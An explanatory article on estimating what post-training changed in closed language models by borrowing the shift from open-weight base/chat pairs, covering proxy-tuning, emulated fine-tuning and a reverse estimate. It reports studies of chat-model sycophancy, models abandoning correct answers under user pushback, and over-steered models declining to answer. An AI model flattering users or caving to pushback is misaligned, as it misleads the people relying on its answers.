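# Estimating what post-training changed in closed language models by using open-weight base and chat pairs

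## Base models, chat models and what outsiders can see

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers build in two broad phases. In *pre-training*, the developer produces a *base model* by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code. *Post-training* is all the later training that turns the base model into a *chat model*, the assistant that people talk to.

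Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and run it. A base model and the chat model made from it form an *open-weight pair* if the weights of both are published. A *closed model* is one whose weights are not published. Outsiders use the chat model through a product or a programming interface (API), often with limited access to its probabilities, and they rarely get access to the base model, so they cannot directly measure what post-training changed.

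Researchers can measure the change post-training made in an open-weight pair and apply it to another model. Two closely related methods, proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning, add the change from a small pair to a larger base model. In principle, researchers could also estimate a closed chat model's unreleased base model by subtracting the change measured in another developer's open pair. Experiments support adding the change, but using subtraction to estimate a base model is an extrapolation.

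### How a language model writes

A language model takes in and produces text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some programs instead always take the most likely token (*greedy decoding*). The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training.

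Suppose a user asks whether a poem is good, and only three tokens can start the reply: Yes, No and Maybe. A base model gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each equals the token's logit minus 2.41, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. That sum is the same for every token in the context, so the gap between two tokens is the same in logits and in log-probabilities. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* when they measure how strongly a model prefers one multiple-choice letter to another. This gap is the log-odds of one letter against the other.

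Many interfaces also offer a temperature setting, which divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits in the example become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of Yes rises to 0.87. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the temperature never changes the tokens' ranking. Raising a chat model's temperature therefore won't recover the base model's probabilities where post-training reordered the tokens.

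### From pre-training to a chat model

The Allen Institute for AI documented every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then *mid-training* on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine more days.

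Mid-training makes the distinction between base and chat models less clear. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Mid-training data often includes text formatted as instructions and answers, and the Olmo 3 team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The released Olmo 3 base model has already been through mid-training, which counts here as part of making a base model. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and comparing it with its chat version will miss whatever it learned in mid-training.

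Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, also known as instruction tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers, wraps them in a chat template whose markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and continues next-token training. Only the answer tokens count toward the training error, as Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) explain in *Position*. This stage mostly changes format. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

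The next stage is preference training. People or other models choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to favor answers like the chosen ones. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) does this with a separate model that scores answers, while *direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the comparisons directly. Lambert describes the effect as largely stylistic, changing the warmth, layout and length of answers. Developers also use this stage to teach a model which requests to refuse. Many then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts math or coding problems and a program checks the answers. This is meant to improve reasoning, typically with long step-by-step working.

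Post-training also changes calibration, though hardly anyone aims to change it. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right. Nearly all the base models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those under a billion parameters, but post-training could break this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the damage to developers optimizing accuracy without measuring calibration. Post-training can also make a model worse at picking at random from a given distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that in the OLMo 2 family, the distance from the target distribution (0 is a perfect match, 1 is no overlap) grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after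 supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after the final reinforcement learning. The base model was already an unreliable sampler.

### What the base model would settle

An outsider who notices that an assistant hedges, flatters or leans to one political side cannot tell from the assistant alone whether the trait came from pretraining or post-training. A developer can revise its example answers or preference data fairly easily, but correcting a habit learned from trillions of tokens of web text requires changes much earlier in training. The source also matters for judging the developer's responsibility, because post-training data reflects more deliberate choices than a crawl of the web does.

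Flattery, or *sycophancy*, is the best-studied case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). The usual explanation is preference training, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) bases its analysis and proposed fix on that mechanism. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by running three benchmarks on every major checkpoint of three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent as high as after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Preference training can therefore amplify flattery even when most of it comes from earlier stages.

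The same results show that the measured effect of post-training depends heavily on the test. From base model to final version, Tülu 3 8B rose from 47.5 to 74.0 percent on a benchmark of advice that validates the user, but fell from 59.0 to 45.7 percent on a benchmark of giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back. Yao and colleagues likewise found two behaviors with separate origins in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model already shifted toward an answer that somebody in the prompt had endorsed, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. This seems to conflict with the pushback scores of Yang and colleagues, whose base models gave way quite often, but the methods differ a lot. Yao and colleagues sent a bare objection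 and measured the probabilities of the answer letters, while Yang and colleagues used escalating rebuttals and had another model judge the written replies.

The disagreement over political lean is even sharper. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven open-weight pairs short accounts of conflicts between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base model of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, at −0.15 in log-odds, while the chat model was at +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. Six of the seven pairs moved toward the developer's home country or region, which on a simple count is too few to rule out luck. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found a shift in American politics, from near the center in three base models to near strong Democrats in their chat versions.

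Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Olmo 3 base model already took the same sides on policy issues as its post-trained versions, though more weakly, and its stances tracked those in its mid-training data with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation is over eight issues and does not show that the data caused the stances. The researchers also asked about different things, but some of the conflict probably arises because it is hard to get an opinion out of a base model. The base version of Mistral 7B gave the two permitted answers, A and B, a combined probability of 0.0004 in English. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have leanings that the quiz did not bring out.

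### The post-training shift

All these comparisons need both members of a pair, and even open-weight developers sometimes hold one back: Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Where both are available, the *post-training shift* gives the change token by token. For each context and each token, it is the chat model's log-probability minus the base model's:

shift(token | context) = log p_chat(token | context) − log p_base(token | context)

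Suppose post-training raises the logits of Yes and Maybe in the poem example by 2 and leaves No alone.

| Opening token | Base logit | Chat logit | Base probability | Chat probability | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.84 | +0.24 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −1.76 |
| Maybe | 0 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | +0.24 |

The logit for "No" stays the same, but "No" loses most of its probability because the other logits rise. The raw logit differences (2, 0, 2) are each 1.76 larger than the corresponding shifts, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

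*KL divergence* is the average difference between each token's log-probabilities under two models, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. In this example, the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model is about 0.15.

In real pairs, the shift is concentrated in a small share of tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 chat answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding and checked where the base model ranked each token the chat model produced. The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. The tokens that shifted most were openers, connectives, apologies and safety disclaimers. This is some evidence that post-training adds hedging, though the study didn't measure hedging directly. The method makes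 the models look more alike because the base model is given the chat model's answer so far, and the most likely continuation of a polite reply is more polite text. Consistent with this, the gap shrank as answers went on.

The amount of change also depends on the training method. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same measure to models trained for reasoning and found 78.9 percent of positions unchanged after supervised fine-tuning but 95.1 percent after reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their result as support for the view that post-training mainly teaches style. Lambert thinks that view is out of date, since reinforcement learning can teach a base model long chains of reasoning that raise its scores, and it takes a growing share of developers' computing. Counting changed tokens cannot settle this, because one different token early in a calculation can change everything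 after it. If most post-training only taught a shared style, one developer's shift might resemble another's fairly well. That assumption becomes less safe as developers do more of their own reasoning training.

### Three things to estimate

Whether the shift measured in an open pair can stand in for the unseen shift in a closed model depends on which of three things one wants to estimate.

The most ambitious target is the closed base model's *next-token probabilities*. The estimate would have to be correct for every token in every context, and any difference between the open pair's shift and the closed model's own shift would become an error in the estimate.

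An auditor may care only about the rate of some behavior, such as how often the base model would flatter the user over a fixed set of prompts. Errors on single tokens can cancel out across many prompts, but they can also build up within a long answer, since each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next. The measured rate also depends on the prompt format and the scoring rule, as well as on the model. Scoring is difficult because a base model continues text rather than trying to help. Chan and colleagues point out that a textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model's wrong answer is not necessarily a failed attempt at the right one. Formatting can also spoil a measurement. Bladon and Bent found that one chat model, GLM 4, put practically all its probability on a line break before answering, and they could read its preference only after supplying the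 line break themselves.

The least demanding aim is a *list of what post-training changed*, with a direction for each item. In the poem example, an estimate that put the base probability of Yes at 0.75 instead of 0.67 would still correctly show that post-training made Yes more likely. Each entry needs to name the test it is based on, because Tülu 3 is more flattering than its base model on the advice benchmark but not on the pushback benchmark.

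## How a small pair's post-training is added to a larger base model

Post-training a very large model takes more computing power than most researchers can get, but post-training a small one takes fairly little. Logit arithmetic subtracts the small base model's next-token scores from the small chat model's and adds the difference to the large base model's scores at each step of generation, without changing the large model's weights.

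### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

The formula comes from work on toxic text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered GPT-2 Large, an early base model from OpenAI, with two more GPT-2 models. They fine-tuned one of these, the "expert", on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned the other, the "anti-expert", on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step they added the difference between the two to the base model's logits:

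steered logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, because the softmax exponentiates them, so the same rule can be written as

steered probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

where ∝ means "proportional to". For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers sampled 25 continuations. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52 percent to about 12 percent, and the smallest experts worked as well as the largest. The steered text was somewhat less fluent.

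Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, put a small chat model in the expert's place and its own base model in the anti-expert's. They called this *proxy-tuning*, and in their main experiments they left α at 1:

proxy-tuned logits = large base logits + small chat logits − small base logits

The last two terms are the small pair's post-training shift, apart from a constant that the softmax removes. The three models must share a vocabulary so that each score refers to the same token in all of them, but the large model can come from a different family.

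### One decoding step

In one example from the proxy-tuning paper, the models are asked who really caused 9/11 and must continue the answer "9/11 was really the doing of". The large model, the 13-billion-parameter (13B) base version of Meta's Llama 2, gives high scores both to "Bush" and to the first pieces of "extremists" and "terrorists". The 7B base model favors the conspiracy theory, while the 7B chat model favors the true answer. Adding the difference between the two small models' scores to the 13B model's scores lowers the score for "Bush", and the 13B model gives the true answer.

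In the earlier poem example, post-training raised the small model's logits for Yes and Maybe by 2. Suppose a larger base model is less likely to answer favorably about the poem.

| Opening token | Small base logit | Small chat logit | Difference | Large base logit | New logit | Large base probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 4 | +2 | 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
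| Maybe | 0 | 2 | +2 | 2 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The small chat model would open with Yes 84 percent of the time, but the steered large model most often opens with Maybe. Post-training raised Yes and Maybe equally, so the steered model keeps the large base model's odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of Maybe. The method is appealing because it should preserve the large model's knowledge wherever post-training did not change the odds between possible answers.

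All three models then receive the same text with the new token added. After the first few tokens, the small models are therefore scoring continuations of an answer that they might not have produced themselves.

### The same formula from reinforcement learning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had arrived at the same arithmetic from theory. Their method, *emulated fine-tuning*, starts from a standard way of describing preference training. For a prompt x and an answer y, let r(x, y) be a reward that measures how good the answer is. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

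average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term favors answers with a high reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by KL divergence, and β sets its weight. The best possible model has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each answer's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula back into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*) for a given prompt. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

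Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so dropping it does not change which answer is better. The remaining term is the log ratio of the chat model's probability for the answer to the base model's. Mitchell and colleagues call this the *implicit reward*. It is the post-training shift for a whole answer, and it equals the sum of the shifts of the answer's tokens.

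This works for any chat model, including one whose developer used only supervised fine-tuning and never had a reward in mind. Whatever the training did, one can write down a reward for which the result is exactly optimal. That makes the derivation general, but it also means that the algebra alone is no evidence that a shift will transfer. The substantive assumption comes in the next step, where the small pair's implicit reward goes together with a different base model:

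π(y | x) ∝ π_large base(y | x) × π_small chat(y | x) / π_small base(y | x)

For this to match real post-training of the large model, that training would have to reward the same answers by the same amounts.

A second gap between theory and practice is that the formula applies to whole answers, and nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could write. Mitchell and colleagues instead rescale the probabilities at each token, as proxy-tuning does. This is only an approximation, because a correct choice of the first token would take into account everything that could follow it.

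Applying the small pair's shift token by token can give different results from applying it to whole answers. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the large base model is equally likely to start with A or B. The small pair's post-training did not change the probabilities for the first token or for what follows B. After A, it raised the probability of "good" from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowered that of "bad" from 0.9 to 0.5, while the large base model gives each of them 0.5. Under the whole-answer formula, the two answers that start with A have a combined weight of 1.39, against 0.5 for the answers that start with B, so the model should start with A 74 percent of the time. Under the token-by-token procedure, it starts with A 50 percent of the time, because there is no shift to apply to the first token. The two procedures agree exactly if the pair's base model and the large base model are the same,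 because then the probabilities already add up to 1 at every step. The experiments below all work token by token, so their results include any error from this difference.

### Scaling up and scaling down

Mitchell and colleagues use *up-scaling* to mean adding a small pair's shift to a large base model. They also tried *down-scaling*, which adds a large pair's shift to a small base model. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who can do it already has the large chat model. But it is useful as an experiment, because up-scaling and down-scaling together show what each stage of training contributes at each size.

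They ran both on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon model families. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large base models between 65 and 180 billion. Each family answered 256 prompts from a set of everyday requests to an assistant and 256 from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged the answers, counting factual errors and estimating how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

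Factual accuracy depended mostly on the size of the pre-trained model, while helpfulness depended mostly on the size of the model that was fine-tuned. Up-scaling closed nearly 70 percent of the gap in factual accuracy between a small chat model and a large one. It also improved helpfulness, but by less. These results fit the view that post-training mainly teaches style.

However, the factual scores depend heavily on the judge. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and paid human annotators agreed only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Random guessing would have produced about 50 percent agreement, because the researchers had chosen a model that made an error in about half its answers. They then examined 30 of the disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them. This suggests that the annotators were less accurate than GPT-4, though GPT-4 also made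 a fair number of mistakes.

### How much of the gap proxy-tuning closed

The proxy-tuning experiments used Llama 2, which Meta had released as base and chat models at 7B, 13B and 70B. Liu and colleagues added the 7B pair's shift to the two larger base models and compared the results with the larger chat models. On five established benchmarks, they measured the share of the gap closed, which is the improvement over the base model divided by the improvement from Meta's own post-training. The average was 91.1 percent for the 13B model and 88.1 percent for the 70B model.

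The individual results at 70B are much less even.

| Test | Base model | Proxy-tuned | Real chat model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), win rate | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM), accuracy | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Toxic output (ToxiGen), lower is better | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
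| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Proxy-tuning did best on following instructions and avoiding toxic text, where changing how a model responds helps a lot. On arithmetic it closed only about half the gap. It still beat the 7B chat model, which scored 23.0, so the larger base model contributed to the result.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned model scored higher than the real chat model, mainly because more of its answers were true (92.3 against 85.8 percent). Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage some of its knowledge, and that proxy-tuning avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged. The extra points are welcome in an assistant, but they are an error in an estimate of what Meta's post-training did to the 70B model, just as a shortfall would be, and they raise the average. If this test's 121 percent were counted as 100, the average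 of the five tests would be about 83 percent.

Proxy-tuning worked less well on code. The small pair was Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B Python, a version that Meta had trained further on code. Adding the pair's shift to the 70B base model raised the score on a test of writing Python functions from 62.0 to 70.7, about a third of the way to the 89.2 that Meta's own 70B code model reached. The small code model alone scored 68.9. Liu and colleagues explain this by regrouping the formula as the small tuned model plus the difference between the two base models. If more general pre-training adds little to a model that already specializes in code, then the large base model can't improve the result much.

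They also found that in arithmetic solutions, proxy-tuning raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where it fills in the result. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Lin and colleagues had found similar kinds of words when they compared Llama 2 base and chat models directly, so the small pair seems to carry over a recognizable part of what post-training does.

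In all these experiments, the researchers added a shift to a large base model they could run and compared the result with a chat model. None of them tried to recover a base model from its chat model. Even when Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to GPT-3.5, a closed chat model, they added a shift to update its knowledge of recent events.

### Choosing the strength

An α of 1 adds the small pair's shift at full size. With an α of 0.5, the steered model in the poem example would open with Yes, No or Maybe with probabilities of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. With an α of 2, the probabilities would be 0.27, 0.01 and 0.72. DExperts used an α of 2 to reduce toxicity and 3.2 to steer text toward positive or negative sentiment.

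Suppose the small model's developer used a penalty weight of β and the large model's developer would have used the same reward with a weight of β′. By the derivation above, the optimal large model has α = β / β′. If β′ is larger than β, the large model stays closer to its base and α is below 1. Outsiders usually don't know either weight, and most post-training has several stages with different settings, so α can't be calculated from this formula.

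Benchmark results don't settle the choice of α either. Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA and scored the answers for truth and informativeness. The share of true answers kept rising with α, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. Their explanation is that a little instruction tuning helps a model address the question, but too much makes it decline to answer. A user can pick whatever balance suits the application, but finding the α that best reproduces a developer's post-training requires comparing the steered model with the developer's real chat model.

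One can also mix shifts. Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness. By varying how strongly each shift was applied, they moved smoothly between helpful and cautious answers without further training.

Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, argue that no single α suits every token, so they recompute it at each step. They look for the α that puts the steered model as far from the large base model, in KL divergence, as the small tuned model is from the small base model. Their program tries up to 20 values at each token, generally between 0 and 2, and keeps the one that gives the closest match. The method relies on the convenient assumption, which they did not establish, that post-training moves a large model just as far as a small one at every step.

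The dynamic method did help in Fan and colleagues' tests, which used Llama 2 13B and five tasks. With 7B experts, the average score was 46.1, against 44.4 for ordinary proxy-tuning and 47.8 for full fine-tuning of the 13B model. Fan and colleagues describe this as closing 96.4 percent of the gap, but that figure is 46.1 divided by 47.8, which ignores the 29.9 that the untuned 13B model already scored. By the measure that Liu and colleagues used, the dynamic method closed about 90 percent of the gap and ordinary proxy-tuning about 81 percent.

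When the small pair is much weaker than the large model, the shift it supplies can carry the small model's mistakes into the large one. In the same study, ordinary proxy-tuning with experts based on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, brought almost no average gain. It raised the 13B model's score on trivia questions from 36.4 to 48.7 but cut its score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 46.1 to 31.5 and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 51.3 to 39.9. The dynamic rule reduced these losses but did not remove them.

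### Unlikely tokens

The formula multiplies by a ratio of two probabilities, and such ratios are unreliable when both are tiny. Suppose a small base model gives a token a probability of one in ten million and its chat version gives it one in a hundred thousand. Both probabilities are practically zero, and the difference between them may be little more than noise from training, but the ratio is 100. If the large base model gives that token a probability of 0.005, its weight after steering is 0.5, and it may well become the most likely next token.

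Liu, Sap and colleagues avoided this in DExperts by keeping only the base model's most likely tokens before applying the shift. They kept the smallest set whose probabilities added up to 0.9, a method known as *top-p* or nucleus sampling. Mitchell and colleagues tried a gentler filter. They rewrote the formula as the small chat model's probability multiplied by the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small base model's, and set that ratio to 1 for any token outside the small chat model's top-p set. Such a token keeps its probability from the small chat model until the final rescaling.

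With the filter's cutoff at 0.95, factual errors per prompt fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, but they rose to 0.352 at 0.9 and 0.348 at 0.8. Helpfulness hardly changed. These differences are small and GPT-4's judgments are uncertain, so it's hard to say that the filter had any effect.

Filtering can also block changes that post-training was meant to make, such as making an unlikely token likely. In one proxy-tuning experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on solutions that mark the final answer with four hash signs. More than 99.7 percent of the large base models' steered answers used the marker, although those models had never had that training. A strict filter on the base model's tokens could have blocked the marker. A large shift on a rare token may therefore be the clearest sign of what post-training did, or it may be noise, and the two small models' probabilities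 alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Long reasoning

The early experiments used models from 2023 or earlier and mostly transferred style, safety and short answers. It wasn't obvious that a shift applied one token at a time could make a model reason at length as newer models do, checking its steps and going back when something looks wrong.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* with a method they call ThinkLogit, which uses the same arithmetic as proxy-tuning. The large model was the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The small chat model was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a small Qwen mathematics model on solutions generated by its reasoning model R1.

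The average score across six mathematics, science and code benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 42.5, a relative gain of 21.5 percent. The steered model outperformed both the large base model and the small reasoning model on every benchmark. It also used many more words associated with backtracking and trying alternatives, which the unmodified base model hardly used.

ThinkLogit improved the large model less than full fine-tuning did. It closed 45 percent of the gap to s1.1-32B, a version of the large model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions, and 30 percent of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000. The second comparison is more informative because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the large counterpart of the small model that supplied the shift. Using a 7B reasoning model instead of the 1.5B one helped a great deal. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model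 scored 14.6. The 1.5B shift raised this to 22.5 and the 7B shift to 35.8, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 45.8.

The failures are typical of a shift that always pushes in one direction. In some cases the steered model lacked the idea needed to solve a problem and reworded the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens before guessing. In another, it correctly worked out that a game position was winning, but soon afterwards listed it as losing and lost track of the pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues let the large model write its first 100 tokens without the shift, because adding it from the start led to repetitive text and the lowest accuracy.

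Zhang and colleagues also used the small Qwen pair to steer large models from three other developers, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose in every case, by up to 25.9 percentage points. Those large models were already chat models, so the experiment shows that a reasoning shift can be added on top of another developer's post-training, but not what that post-training had changed.

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports higher rates of recovery, using small Qwen 2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. On six mathematics benchmarks, adding the 14B pair's shift to the 32B base model produced 84.8 percent of the improvement from training the 32B model itself with reinforcement learning, and adding the 7B pair's shift produced 63.4 percent. The small models are much closer in size to the large one than in ThinkLogit. The type of training probably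 matters too, because reinforcement learning changes fewer tokens than fine-tuning on another model's solutions. Ouyang and colleagues also found that more of the improvement carried over when the two sizes' shifts pointed in more similar directions. A strength of 0.5 worked best on the benchmark where they varied it, while Zhang and colleagues got their best results at 1.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They fed 50 solutions by the 32B model trained with reinforcement learning to the 32B base model, whose first choice matched the next token 95.2 percent of the time. The steered model's first choice matched 96.4 percent of the time. Steering therefore removed only about a quarter of the mismatches, even though it recovered a much larger share of the improvement in test scores. Some of the remaining differences may be harmless, such as a choice between two equally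 good words, and checking only first choices misses changes in probability that don't alter the ranking. But a steered model can evidently score almost as well as the post-trained model while differing from it at most of the tokens that post-training changed.

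## Running the arithmetic backwards and what it assumes

Proxy-tuning starts from a base model and adds the effect of post-training. An auditor of a closed model has the chat model and wants the base model, so the auditor has to subtract that effect instead.

For any model, the chat log-probability is the base log-probability plus the post-training shift, an identity that Mitchell and colleagues use to build emulated fine-tuning. Subtracting a model's own shift from its chat log-probabilities therefore recovers the base model exactly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) undoes a fine-tune this way, but with access to both checkpoints. An outsider doesn't have both, so the *reverse estimate* instead subtracts the shift of an open-weight pair, called the *surrogate pair*.

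### The reverse estimate

For each token in a given context,

estimated base log-probability = closed chat log-probability − (open chat log-probability − open base log-probability) − log Z

The part in brackets is the open pair's shift. After the subtraction the probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the last term rescales them. In terms of probabilities, the same formula is

estimated base probability = closed chat probability × (open base probability / open chat probability) / Z

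where Z is the sum of these products over every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a user asks a contested question and the reply can open in only three ways, each of which counts as one token.

| Opening | Closed chat | Open chat | Open base | Open base / open chat | Product | Estimated closed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
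| It depends | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.76, gives the last column. On this estimate, the closed base model usually took a side, and post-training made it hedge 80 percent of the time.

### The error

The closed chat log-probability is the real base log-probability plus the closed model's true shift. Putting that into the formula and subtracting the real base log-probability from both sides leaves the error:

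log estimated base − log real base = (closed model's true shift − open pair's shift) − log Z

Since log Z is the same for every token, the estimate is exact if the two shifts differ only by a constant in each context. Emulated fine-tuning relies on the same assumption.

Nothing in the closed chat model's output can confirm this. For any base distribution that gives every token some probability, some shift would produce exactly the chat model that the auditor observes, so the chat probabilities alone can't rule out any such base model. The sum of the products, 0.76 here, isn't a reliable check either. Identical shifts would make it exactly 1, but two quite different shifts can also do so by chance. Shifts that differ by a constant give a sum other than 1 and still lead to the right estimate.

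Suppose the closed model's true shift from post-training is half the open pair's, apart from a constant. Its real base probabilities are then about 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46, so the real base model already hedged nearly half the time. The table compares it with three possible stand-ins, using KL divergence weighted by the real base model's probabilities.

| Distribution | Yes | No | It depends | KL divergence from the real base |
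|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real closed base | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Reverse estimate | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Closed chat model, left as it is | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Open base model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The reverse estimate is hardly closer to the truth than the chat model it started from. The subtraction moved the probability of "It depends" in the right direction but overshot the true value by about as much as the chat model had missed it.

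*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) shows that when two models are close to each other, the KL divergence between them is about half the variance of the gap between their log-probabilities. That gap is the difference between the two shifts for the reverse estimate, and the closed model's whole shift for the unaltered chat model. By this approximation, subtracting a borrowed shift of the same size as the true one helps only if the correlation between them is above 0.5. If the borrowed shift is twice as large, subtracting it gives no improvement even when the correlation is perfect, which is roughly what happened in the example. Scaling the borrowed shift by an α of 0.5 would have given the exact answer there, but an auditor cannot learn that value from the closed chat model.

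### Circularity

In the open pair, the odds of "It depends" against "Yes" rose from 0.2 to 3.5, a factor of 17.5. In the closed model, they appear to have risen from 0.46 to 8, also a factor of 17.5. The two factors have to match because the auditor estimated the closed model's base odds by dividing its chat odds by the open pair's factor.

A second closed chat model that rarely hedges gives the same result. If it opens with Yes, No and "It depends" at probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, its estimated base probabilities are about 0.55, 0.44 and 0.005, so the odds of "It depends" against "Yes" again appear to have risen by a factor of 17.5. The method would give the same factor for a model that had no post-training. An auditor could therefore conclude that post-training made the closed model hedge more without ever prompting it.

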